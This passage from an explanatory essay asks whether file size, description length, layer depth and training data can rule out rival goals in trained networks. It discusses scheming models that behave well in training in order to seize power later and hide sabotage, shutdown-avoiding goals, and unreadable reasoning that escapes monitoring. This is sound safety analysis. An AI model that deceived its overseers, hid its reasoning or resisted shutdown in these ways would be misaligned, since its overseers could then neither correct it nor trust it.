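The theorem also concerns only the network with the smallest norm, and training may end at one with much larger weights. Any network of this type can be converted into a program, but the program is short only if most of the weights are zero. If the trillion-parameter network were a looped transformer with no zero weights, naming the columns alone would take 10^12 × 40 = 4 × 10^13 bits, two and a half times the size of its file.

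Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that choosing small weights at random doesn't amount to choosing programs from the universal prior, though such an equivalence would be more useful. Suppose we draw the weights of larger and larger networks independently. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce output. Musat leaves open whether networks with ever more nonzero weights might still give a sensible distribution over programs. The paper is a preprint, and Musat reports having used language models extensively to construct the proofs and having checked the models' proposals.

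### Small circuits and shortest networks

Most language models have a fixed stack of layers and don't loop in this way within a single step. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies residual networks, or ResNets, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Jacot measures simplicity by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates the network's function. This differs from program length, because a short program that runs for a long time can require a very large circuit.

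Jacot defines a quantity R for a ResNet as the sum of its parameters' absolute values, weighted by how sensitive the output is to each parameter. However large the network is, one can delete all but R²/ε² of its connections, up to a constant factor, without changing the output by more than ε. A ResNet with a small R therefore has a small circuit. Jacot also proves a partial converse, that sufficiently smooth functions with small circuits have ResNets with a small R.

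But in the worst case, converting a circuit into a ResNet and back squares the number of gates. A circuit of a million gates takes about 42 million bits to describe, because each gate needs two bits for its type and 20 for each of its two inputs. Squaring the number of gates gives a trillion, which take about 8 × 10^13 bits, five times the size of the trillion-parameter network's file. Jacot thinks this worst case might arise only for some functions, but until someone shows that, the result doesn't give a useful count. It does support the idea that training with small weights favours simple functions.

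*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) shows what one could do with the shortest network if one had it. The paper defines a small programming language with loops, if-statements and basic arithmetic, and converts each program into an ordinary ReLU network. A loop becomes a group of layers repeated many times, so a description of the network can give the group once, and the number of repetitions.

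The main example is checking whether a number is prime. Suppose we draw n whole numbers at random from 1 to N, label each one "prime" or "not prime", and, from the networks that get all n labels right, choose the one with the shortest description. The probability that this network mislabels a new random number from the same range is at most on the order of (ln N)/n. The method works because a prime-checking program is short and relatively few networks have descriptions that short, so random examples soon rule out the ones that are often wrong.

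If N is a billion, about one number in 20 is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" is right 95% of the time. Doing clearly better requires n to be well above (ln N)², or about 430, multiplied by a constant that the formula leaves out. In the general version of the theorem, the error bound grows with the cube of the number of statements in the program and the square of the number of variables, which is a factor of 100,000 for a program with ten of each.

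In this setting, a short description makes elimination work. But ordinary training may not find the shortest network, and the guarantee covers only new numbers drawn in the same way as the examples. A network that labels numbers correctly up to a billion and incorrectly above that could still satisfy the guarantee.

### How far language models compress

The simplest way to compress a language model is quantisation, which rounds each parameter to one of a few values. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) call 3 to 4 bits per parameter a reasonable compromise between size and performance. They also mention work at 1.58 bits, which allows three values per parameter. They rounded models from the Pythia family to 4 bits. The rounded models predicted text slightly worse than the originals, and the difference was smaller for larger models.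 The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, didn't quantise properly, so they left it out.

Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the trillion-parameter network's file from 1.6 × 10^13 bits to 4 × 10^12. This excludes about 2^(1.2 × 10^13) candidates for every one that remains, but 2^(4 × 10^12) still remain, a number with 1.2 trillion digits. These are candidates for the rounded copy, which may behave differently from the original network on some inputs.

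Other researchers have compressed models much further to prove generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new text than on its training text. These bounds are stronger for models with shorter descriptions. Lotfi and colleagues started from a network with random weights and trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed rule expanded into changes to the weights. Anyone can regenerate the random weights from the seed, so only the list needs storing.

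Compression made the models' predictions much worse. For GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the compressed version with the best bound needed 10.53 bits to encode each token of new text. The same model trained normally needed 4.35, and random guessing would need 15.62. This is like choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens instead of about 20. Lotfi and colleagues note that their compressed model often produced ungrammatical text, and Finzi and colleagues write that compression of this kind, by a factor of more than 100, "cripples model performance". A developer can therefore learn very little about the normally trained model from a short description of the compressed one.

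Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a network takes in during training. At each step, they subtracted the finished network's loss from the current network's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and they added up the differences. For a network with N parameters, the total was about 6 × 10^5 × √N bits. With a trillion parameters this would be 6 × 10^11 bits, or 0.6 bits per parameter, though the formula comes from models at least 80 times smaller. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes this kind of estimate as not rigorous. The estimate is the difference between the lengths of two codes, and that difference isn't the length of any file from which one could rebuild the network.

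*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get a valid code for a network from its training process. The network, called the student, generates many candidate pieces of text. A teacher network, which learns from real data, picks one for the student to train on, and the process repeats. Anyone with the same starting network and random seed can generate the same candidates, so the description only has to list the picks. Each pick takes few bits when the student and teacher make similar predictions. Repeating the training with the listed picks rebuilds the student exactly.

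For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, the description took about one bit per parameter, and larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach a given level of performance, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

Producing such a file for a large model would be impractical, because the time to find each pick grows exponentially with the number of bits it takes. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate how long the file would be. The length is enough for counting, since a network with a k-bit description belongs to the set whether or not anyone has written the description down. A more serious limitation is that the description rebuilds the student, not the teacher. The student might match the teacher on nearly all text and still differ in a rare situation where the teacher's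 goal would matter.

The table applies these figures to the trillion-parameter network. The last column shows how many one-page goals, at 24,000 bits each, would fit in a description of that length.

| Method | Total bits | What the description gives | One-page goals that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit file | 1.6 × 10^13 | The network itself | 670 million |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 4 × 10^12 | A copy that predicts slightly less well | 170 million |
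| Three values per parameter | 1.6 × 10^12 | A network restricted to those values | 66 million |
| Qiu and colleagues, at 1 bit per parameter | 10^12 | A student that imitates the network | 42 million |
| Finzi and colleagues' estimate from training loss | 6 × 10^11 | Nothing, as it is only an estimate | 25 million |
| Compression by a factor of 100 | 1.6 × 10^11 | A badly damaged network, judging by GPT-2 small | 7 million |

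### From short descriptions to few rivals

These counts all assume a code fixed in advance, and K depends on the code. A program written in one language will run in another if we add an interpreter, so the two values of K differ by at most the length of an interpreter. A 100,000-bit interpreter would be a ten-millionth the length of a 10^12-bit description of a network, but far longer than a ten-token instruction, which takes 170 bits.

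For example, one language might have a short built-in command for "get the coin" and need 200 extra bits to spell out "get to the end of the level", while another does the reverse. Under the universal prior, the coin goal is then 2^200 times as probable as the end-of-level goal in the first language and 2^200 times less probable in the second. Musat calls this dependence on language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, since one could choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity on finite data. According to Musat, Ebtekar and colleagues propose solving this by measuring the length of programs that have access to all existing information.

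The limit of 2^(k+1) holds in every description language, but which functions fall under it depends on the language. A developer who wants to rule out rival goals needs to know which goals are in the set as well as how many there are.

A description that is longer than necessary also leaves room in the set for programs with other goals. Suppose the shortest program for a network with the intended goal has k − s bits, but the best available compressor finds only a k-bit program. The programs of k bits or fewer then include roughly 2^s versions of the shortest program with extra instructions attached, such as "from next January, pursue something else". If a description of 10^12 bits is 1% longer than necessary, the extra instructions can take up 10^10 bits, or about 400,000 pages. Nobody can certify that a description is the shortest, so we can't put an upper limit on s.

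Even a perfect compressor might not rule out the worrying rival goals either. "Keep moving right" is probably a shorter program than "find the coin on the screen and go to it". If so, any length limit that allows the coin-finding program also allows the one that keeps moving right.

The biggest problem is that most of a language model's description probably has little to do with its goal. The model also stores grammar, facts and several programming languages. The number of possible goals depends only on how many bits encode the goal, and we can't work that out from the length of the whole description. A better compressor might shorten only the part that encodes grammar and facts.

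A developer who has the file already knows which network it contains, out of all the networks with descriptions that short. But the developer lacks a method for determining the network's goal, and compressing the file doesn't provide one.

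## Which goals does limited computational depth rule out?

The limits so far concern how much a network can store, but a network can also take only a limited number of steps before it has to answer. If a goal needs more steps than that, a developer might be able to rule it out without running any tests.

A transformer produces text one token at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through its layers in order. Each layer works on all positions in the text at once, but it needs the previous layer's output before it can start. If the trillion-parameter network has 100 layers, it does 100 rounds of work per token. A longer text adds work to each round but doesn't change the number of rounds.

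### What one pass can compute

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalize this observation by proving that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. They assume that the numbers inside the network have at most a constant multiple of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is close to the 16 or 32 bits that real networks use.

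A problem is in TC⁰ if it can be solved by shallow circuits of threshold gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n. The longest chain of gates from input to output must stay below a fixed length, however long the input is. Taking a majority vote is in TC⁰ because a single gate can do it.

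TC⁰ circuits probably cannot determine whether any route connects two places on a map, a problem known as graph connectivity. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes this as a common conjecture. The obvious method follows the roads outwards from the starting point, which can take more steps on a larger map. Merrill and Sabharwal's list of excluded problems includes solving systems of linear equations, planning, and propositional satisfiability, which asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

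### Which exclusions have proofs

Most of these exclusions rest on conjectures. Nobody knows whether TC⁰ contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). If it does, a fixed number of layers is enough to solve linear equations and determine graph connectivity. Excluding satisfiability takes a weaker assumption, that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that either.

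A few exclusions have been proved. If the numbers inside the network have a fixed number of bits however long the text gets, the network is limited to AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot take a majority vote. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that a strict version of TC⁰ excludes the permanent, which is a sum of products with one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column of a square table. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) places slightly idealised transformers in that version. However, it is hard to think of a worrying goal that depends on permanents.

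Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove an exclusion that sounds more useful. Their task resembles following a chain of references, in which each answer determines where to look next. A transformer with L layers cannot follow a chain of L references unless it is wide enough, while one with L + 1 layers can do so at a small width. The proof applies if

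H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the dimension of each head and p is the number of bits per number. With two layers and a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06. In real models, the left-hand side runs to many thousands, so the theorem doesn't exclude anything for them.

The TC⁰ result has a similar weakness, because it concerns behavior as inputs grow without limit. A network that reads at most a million tokens has finitely many possible inputs, so some circuit of fixed depth, perhaps an astronomically large one, gives the right answer to all of them. Ruling out a goal for a particular network would require knowing what its layers can compute on inputs of realistic length.

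### How far 100 layers reach

Merrill and Sabharwal calculate this for some problems in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). For graph connectivity, their transformer first records which places a single road joins. It then combines these records to find the pairs that at most two roads join, then four, then eight. Each doubling takes two layers, and the rest of the method takes 18, so a map with n places needs

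18 + 2 log₂ n

layers, with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, 100 layers are enough for about a trillion places. But the transformer also needs n² tokens to write down the map and n³ blank tokens as working space, so a text of a million tokens has room for only 99 places. Those need just 32 layers. The network would run out of text long before it ran out of depth.

This shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. Training did find something similar for a related task, tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers and measured how many rearrangements each could follow. Adding about five layers doubled that number, while doubling the width of the layers added only about seven rearrangements.

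### Written steps and loops

A chain of thought lifts the limit because it feeds the result of the last layer back into the first. With 10,000 tokens of chain of thought, the 100-layer network can do a million sequential steps.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of steps a transformer writes out affects which problems it can solve. With t written steps, a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. A Turing machine can in turn imitate the transformer in about t² + n² steps, where n is the input length, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table combines these results with Merrill and Sabharwal's later results on looping, in which the network applies the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. The exact results assume an idealised form of attention.

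| Extra computation for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Blank tokens, up to any fixed power of n | Exactly TC⁰ |
| About log n written steps | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n written steps | Every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, and nothing that takes a Turing machine much more than n² steps |
| Written steps up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
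| About log n loops, with blank tokens | Exactly TC¹, which includes graph connectivity |

A few written steps add little because a circuit can try every possible text in parallel. With a two-word vocabulary, for example, there are only n different texts of log₂ n words. A loop is more powerful because it passes on everything the network has computed at every position, while a written step passes on only one token.

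A network can solve more problems when it is allowed to write more intermediate steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that some problems cannot be solved in any fixed multiple of n steps but can be solved in n^1.01 steps, and that similar gaps exist at larger numbers of steps. Their proof does not depend on any conjecture, because it builds on a 1965 theorem that ordinary computers can solve more problems when they have more time. A developer who wants to rule out a goal because the network's depth is limited therefore has to specify how much the network may write.

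### Storing, recognising and pursuing a goal

Suppose a network's goal is to seat 60 wedding guests at three tables so that no two enemies share a table. Storing this goal as a 20-token instruction takes only 340 bits.

Recognising a good seating plan is also easy. The network checks whether any two enemies share a table. There are at most 1,770 pairs of enemies, and it can check all of them at once. One more gate then confirms that no check found a match. This takes only a few rounds, however many guests there are.

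Finding a good plan is much harder. There are 3^60, or about 4 × 10^28, ways to assign the guests to tables. If the network tried one plan per layer, it could try 100 in one pass. If it wrote each plan out in 60 tokens, it could fit about 17,000 in a million-token chain of thought. One better method is to seat guests one at a time and go back whenever someone cannot be placed. Ordinary software can solve many lists of this size that way, but it still takes a long series of steps, each depending on the last. In general the seating problem is as hard as satisfiability, and no known method avoids very long searches on the worst lists.

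If the usual conjectures hold, limited depth rules out the hypothesis that the network finds a good seating plan in one pass whenever one exists, for guest lists of every length. The network could still have the goal of keeping enemies apart. For example, it might pursue that goal by seating the most quarrelsome guests first, a method that sometimes fails.

Limited computational depth makes it harder to rule out goals from a network's behaviour. If a network planning a seating chart puts two enemies together, it may have a goal other than keeping enemies apart, or it may have failed to find a better plan. Skalse and colleagues showed that even optimal behaviour is consistent with many reward functions. A network with too few computational steps to find the best plan doesn't behave optimally, so its mistakes are weaker evidence against any particular goal.

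Limited depth can also make it hard for a network to recognise success. Suppose the goal is to keep every village on a map reachable by road. Checking this means solving graph connectivity, and on a large enough map a network may not have enough layers to do it in one pass. It might instead count open roads and try to keep that number high. Limited depth would then have ruled out the original goal as something the network can check directly, but replaced it with a cruder one.

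The rival goals in CoinRun need little computational depth, since an agent can recognise and pursue any of them in a few simple steps. A depth limit that allows the intended goal also allows its rivals, as a limit on description length does.

### Does a hidden goal take too many steps?

Limited depth could still count against rival goals that require extra reasoning. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers this argument as it applies to schemers, systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal. It also has to keep checking whether it's time to stop behaving well, and its developers may set traps for it. If it sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage. A network that simply wants to do well in training needs none of this reasoning.

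Carlsmith weighs the extra steps that scheming requires against a possible advantage, which is that many different long-term goals would motivate it, including some that are simple to represent. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of them. Representing a more complicated goal might take at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter network, or 0.0001%. The share of steps is a thousand times larger than the share of parameters, and Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra steps outweigh the advantage of a simpler goal.

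But the two percentages measure different things. A network may have more layers than it needs and still have too few parameters, or the reverse, and training responds to how much each shortage hurts the score. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and says it may not apply if the network can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or store the result.

Memory greatly reduces the share of steps a decision takes, because later passes can read what earlier ones computed. At Carlsmith's rate of ten steps per layer, the 100-layer network can take 1,000 steps per token, so a ten-step decision takes 1% of one pass. If the network decides once and then writes 10,000 tokens, the decision takes ten steps out of ten million, or 0.0001%, which is the same percentage as Carlsmith's estimate for the parameters.

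People who expect scheming to be easy reply that it takes little reasoning, because a capable system only has to notice that it will achieve more if nobody modifies it, and that behaving well in training prevents modification. Carlsmith finds this plausible for the decision to play along, but less so for judging when it is safe to stop, especially under close monitoring. He also thinks the extra computation for both could easily be too small to affect training, unless training is demanding enough to respond to a difference of 0.1%.

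Another argument is that shallow computations are more common among the possible parameter settings. In a network of 100 layers, a computation that takes 20 consecutive layers can begin at any of 81 layers. Two separate computations of 10 layers each can begin at 91 × 91 = 8,281 combinations of layers. If a hidden goal requires one long chain of reasoning and honest behaviour requires two short ones, there are about 100 times as many places to put the honest computations. But a factor of 100 is less than 7 bits, and a single parameter has 16 bits, so the advantage would disappear if honest behaviour needed even one more parameter set to an exact value. The number of places alone is therefore weak evidence against hidden goals.

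A schemer could also reason in its chain of thought. It has far more steps there, so the speed argument is weak, but developers can read the text. Carlsmith mentions that developers could put systems under more time pressure or make them plan in readable text, though either might make the systems less capable. Hidden goals therefore depend mostly on how much a model can work out without writing anything down.

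### Reasoning without written steps

Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* tests this ability indirectly, using maths problems that a model must answer immediately. It rates each problem by how long a typical entrant in the AIME, an American maths competition, would take to solve it. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 estimated these times, and Redwood Research says that timing real people would be better.

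*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy maths competition problems with no written reasoning, and 51% when meaningless text such as "1 2 3" came before the answer. Earlier tests had found no such benefit for models released before 2024. In theory, filler tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel but not more in sequence, so the improvement probably comes from parallel work. A model that can solve competition problems this way can probably also do ten steps of reasoning about its training, though maths is only a rough guide to that kind of reasoning.

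The number of layers is a useful measure of unwritten reasoning only if the network doesn't loop. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a more general measure, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026. This measure is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. For the 100-layer network, the chain is about 100 layers long. If the network runs through its layers ten times before writing each token, the chain is about 1,000 layers long, but the file stays the same size.

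Leading models may already work this way. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI used looped transformers in its GPT-6 Astra model. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) states that the model's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6's.

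## How many rival goals does the training data leave standing?

File size, description length and depth limit what a network could be, even without considering its training. The training data narrow the possibilities further, because a goal that would have produced different behaviour in training is probably not the one the network learned. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level both fit the network's behaviour. How many other goals also fit depends on which situations the training left out.

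### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, formally define the goals that remain compatible with an agent's training. They divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. The training-compatible goal set contains every list under which the agent's action in each visited state is the best one available.

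Their example is CoinRun, where during training the agent only visited states with the coin at the end of the level. The reward functions that fit this training include some that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end. They also include much stranger ones, because training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited. If each reward has 16 bits, there are 2^16,000 ways to set the rewards of 1,000 unvisited states, and all of them fit the training data.

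Strictly, this also requires that the agent could not have moved from a visited state to an unvisited one. If it could, a huge reward in the unvisited state would have made its training behaviour a mistake. Levels with a relocated coin meet this requirement, since no action in one CoinRun level leads into another level.

### Why most of these goals avoid shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. Shutdown leads to a terminal state, whose reward the agent collects once. The other actions lead to more unvisited states, some of which are recurrent, meaning the agent can return to them again and again. No reward is negative.

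For any goal under which shutdown is the best action, the terminal state must have a higher reward than any recurrent state that the agent can visit often enough. Otherwise, the agent would do better by visiting that recurrent state repeatedly. Swapping the terminal state's reward with that of one such recurrent state creates a new goal under which avoiding shutdown is better, because the agent can collect the larger reward many times by staying on and gets only the smaller one by shutting down. The new goal is still compatible with the training data, because the swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent did not visit in training.

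If there are n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown gives n different goals that don't. No two shutdown goals give the same swapped goal, because one can always undo the swap by finding the suitable recurrent state with the highest reward. So at least

n / (n + 1)

of the goals in each permutation class avoid shutdown. A permutation class is a set of goals that contain the same rewards and differ only in which unvisited state has which reward.

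With n = 9, there are ten states, the terminal state and nine recurrent ones. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the 1 can go in ten places. The agent prefers shutdown only when the 1 is on the terminal state, so 90% of the goals avoid shutdown. In other classes the share is higher. Suppose the rewards are the numbers 1 to 10, the discount rate is 0.9, and the agent can reach any recurrent state in one step and stay there. Staying is worth ten times that state's reward. Even if the terminal state has the 10, the agent can get 90 by staying in the state with the 9, so it avoids shutdown under all 3,628,800 arrangements of the rewards.

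The high discount rate matters because it determines which recurrent states are suitable. A recurrent state that takes 30 steps to reach is worth less than half of one immediate visit at a discount rate of 0.9, but about 75 visits at 0.99. The rule against negative rewards also matters, because if every state, including the terminal one, has a reward of −1, the best action is to shut down. An agent that shuts down receives the −1 once, while one that stays on receives it at every step.

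The result depends mostly on two assumptions about the unvisited states. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot get back from the new state to any state it saw in training. If training had covered the nine recurrent states, changing their rewards might make the agent's training behaviour suboptimal, and the swaps would no longer be allowed. They also assume that the agent does learn a goal, and that training picks it uniformly at random from the compatible set. The proof only counts goals, and this random draw turns the count into a probability. The result would still hold if only the goals within each permutation class were equally likely, but even that fails if agents tend to apply what they learned in training to new states that look similar.

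### How much information training supplies

Specifying every parameter of the trillion-parameter network takes 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Developers often train language models on preference labels, each of which records which of two answers a person judged better. A label has two possible values, so a million labels carry at most 10^6 bits, one sixteen-millionth of what the parameters require. They usually carry less, because labels are partly predictable. If one could guess each label correctly nine times out of ten, the average label would carry 0.47 bits.

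Right-or-wrong marking in reinforcement learning supplies similarly little information, at most about one bit per answer. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives totals for two training runs. One used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of 320,000 bits. The other produced the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 5.3 million attempts. In the maths experiments, training an adapter with 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. This is what one would expect if the model had little information to absorb, though it doesn't show that each answer supplied a full bit. The essay *bits per sample* argues that for most of training, a sample in reinforcement learning carries far less information than one in supervised learning. If a model gets only 1% of its answers right, each result carries about 0.08 bits on average.

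Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, supplies a signal on every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters and was trained on about 10^13 tokens, with roughly 3 bits to learn from each token. That makes 3 × 10^13 bits, almost twice the size of the example network's file. Finzi and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter network actually takes in far less, 6 × 10^11 bits, but this is still about 100,000 times as much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning could have supplied.

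| Training signal | Bits, at most | Compared with the 16-bit file | One-page goals it could spell out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' maths run | 3.2 × 10^5 | One fifty-millionth | 13 |
| A million preference labels | 10^6 | One sixteen-millionth | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 5.3 × 10^6 | One three-millionth | 220 |
| Pretraining on 10^13 tokens at 3 bits each | 3 × 10^13 | About twice as large | 1.25 billion |

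The comparison with the file exaggerates the shortage, because labels don't need to determine the parameters that store grammar, and a million bits is more than enough to specify a goal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a related point about skills. It argues that although reinforcement learning supplies very few bits, all of them concern success at the task, while most of what pretraining supplies is irrelevant to it. A few bits can therefore improve a model quickly if the pretrained model can almost do the task already, but they could not teach it a language from scratch. The essay adds that a small change to a large model's parameters can change its behaviour a lot.

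However, the argument assumes that the reward specifies the task perfectly, and even a perfect reward may not identify the goal. In CoinRun, for example, all the bits of information were about success at the task, but the agents still learned to ignore the coin.

### Information that separates nothing

A training result helps to choose between two goals only if they make different results likely. For the two CoinRun goals, Bayes' rule gives

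P(coin | record) / P(end | record) = [P(coin) / P(end)] × [P(record | coin) / P(record | end)],

where the record is everything the agent did in training. When the coin is always at the end of the level, both goals predict the same record, so the last ratio is 1. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested had trained on 100,000 such levels, and all of them together left the odds where they started.

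The totals in the table are therefore upper limits on the information training gives about the goal, and the true amounts may be much smaller. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million results could in principle single out one goal from 2^5,300,000, but only if each result excluded half of the remaining goals. If only one result in 10,000 did so, the results would supply 530 bits about the goal, far fewer than the 24,000 bits in a one-page goal. Pretraining has the same weakness on a larger scale, since two networks can predict text equally well and still act differently when they control something.

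*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if they have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. It proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, but does not estimate how often this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists this failure as one of the ways models become misaligned, with the agent that ignored the coin as its example.

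### Predicting what an agent will do in a new environment

A developer who can't determine an agent's goal might still be able to predict its actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how well an observer can do this under assumptions that favour the observer. The observer knows what the agent is maximising and has seen the results of its choices in one environment. The agent always takes the action it expects to do best. Its world model, the set of causes and effects that would account for its choices, is correct about what each action leads to in that environment, but the observer doesn't know what the model implies in other environments.

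The observer can rule out an action in a new environment if some other action is better under every world model that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training environment, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure. Among these patients, A always works and B works half the time. In the new environment, the system treats patients who are taking a second drug, which gives all of them that blood pressure.

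Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to A or B while taking the drug. A could fail or work for all of them, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and B's from 20% to 80%. In some world models that fit the data, A is ahead by 80 percentage points, and in others B is ahead by 40. The observer can't rule out either treatment, although A had the better record in training.

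The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let p be the share of training cases in which the new condition already held, and let s_A and s_B be the two success rates in those cases. In the worst case for A, it fails in every other case and B succeeds in every other case. So the observer can rule out B only if p × s_A is greater than p × s_B + (1 − p), which means

p > 1 / (1 + s_A − s_B).

In the medical example the success rates differ by 0.5, so p has to be above two-thirds. If they differed by 0.1, p would have to be above 91%. Even if A always worked and B never did, p would have to be above one half. This version of the condition applies when p is the same for both treatments and the system knows nothing else about the patient. The full theorem covers other cases too.

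The bounds are therefore informative when the new environment mostly repeats conditions that were common in training. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always at the end, so p is zero and an observer can't rule out anything. The agent could, for example, value the reward and have a world model in which the wall causes it.

The bounds get tighter when the observer sees the agent in several environments or knows more about the causes at work. For example, if blood pressure had nothing to do with the patients' other characteristics, the 40% would be a fair guide to everyone. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something has changed, and not how, no amount of earlier data rules out any action.

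An agent might also maximise something slightly different from what the observer measures. Suppose that when the medical records show success, the system's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The bound then allows B to be ahead by up to 64 points instead of 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, B could be ahead by the full 100. These are worst cases over every possible world model, including very odd ones. A typical agent may be much easier to predict, but an observer needs some further reason to exclude the odd ones.

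### Goals and mistakes

The same behaviour fits even more goals if the agent may choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, either perfectly or with mistakes. They wrote about inferring what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

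Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof is that the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level may have the goal of reaching the end and be good at it. It may instead have the goal of getting the coin but fail to recognise coins that aren't next to a wall. Or it may have the goal of staying away from the end and always choose the worst possible action. All three descriptions can be made to predict the same moves on every level, so testing more levels won't show which is right. This makes the problem worse than the one Skalse and colleagues studied, where watching an optimal agent in new environments can narrow down its reward function.

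A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. One can turn a description of the behaviour into a complete explanation by adding a reward of zero for everything and a planner that ignores rewards. One can also assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Both methods add only a few instructions to the description. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to describe it, so these empty explanations are close to the shortest possible. A realistic explanation of a person is probably longer, since it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are.

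Explanations based on a goal and on its exact opposite are also about the same length. The behaviour stays the same if every reward changes sign and the planner minimises reward instead of maximising it. These claims, like others about description length, depend on the language used to write the description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they hold in any reasonable language, but nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable".

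The explanations all predict the same behaviour while the agent stays the same, but their predictions differ if its abilities change. With better vision, an agent that had failed to recognise the coin would start to fetch it, while an agent with the goal of reaching the end would still run past it. Developers improve their systems all the time, so the difference matters to them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. Developers can also look inside a neural network. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help. When the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state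 didn't represent the coin. If that is right, and a goal has to be an objective represented inside the network, getting the coin wasn't this agent's goal.

### How varied training data shrinks the set

Training in a new kind of situation rules out the goals that would have produced different behaviour there. If a network could have either of two goals in each of 50 kinds of situation, there would be 2^50 possible combinations. Training in 40 of those kinds, with a reward that distinguishes the two goals, would leave 2^10, or 1,024.

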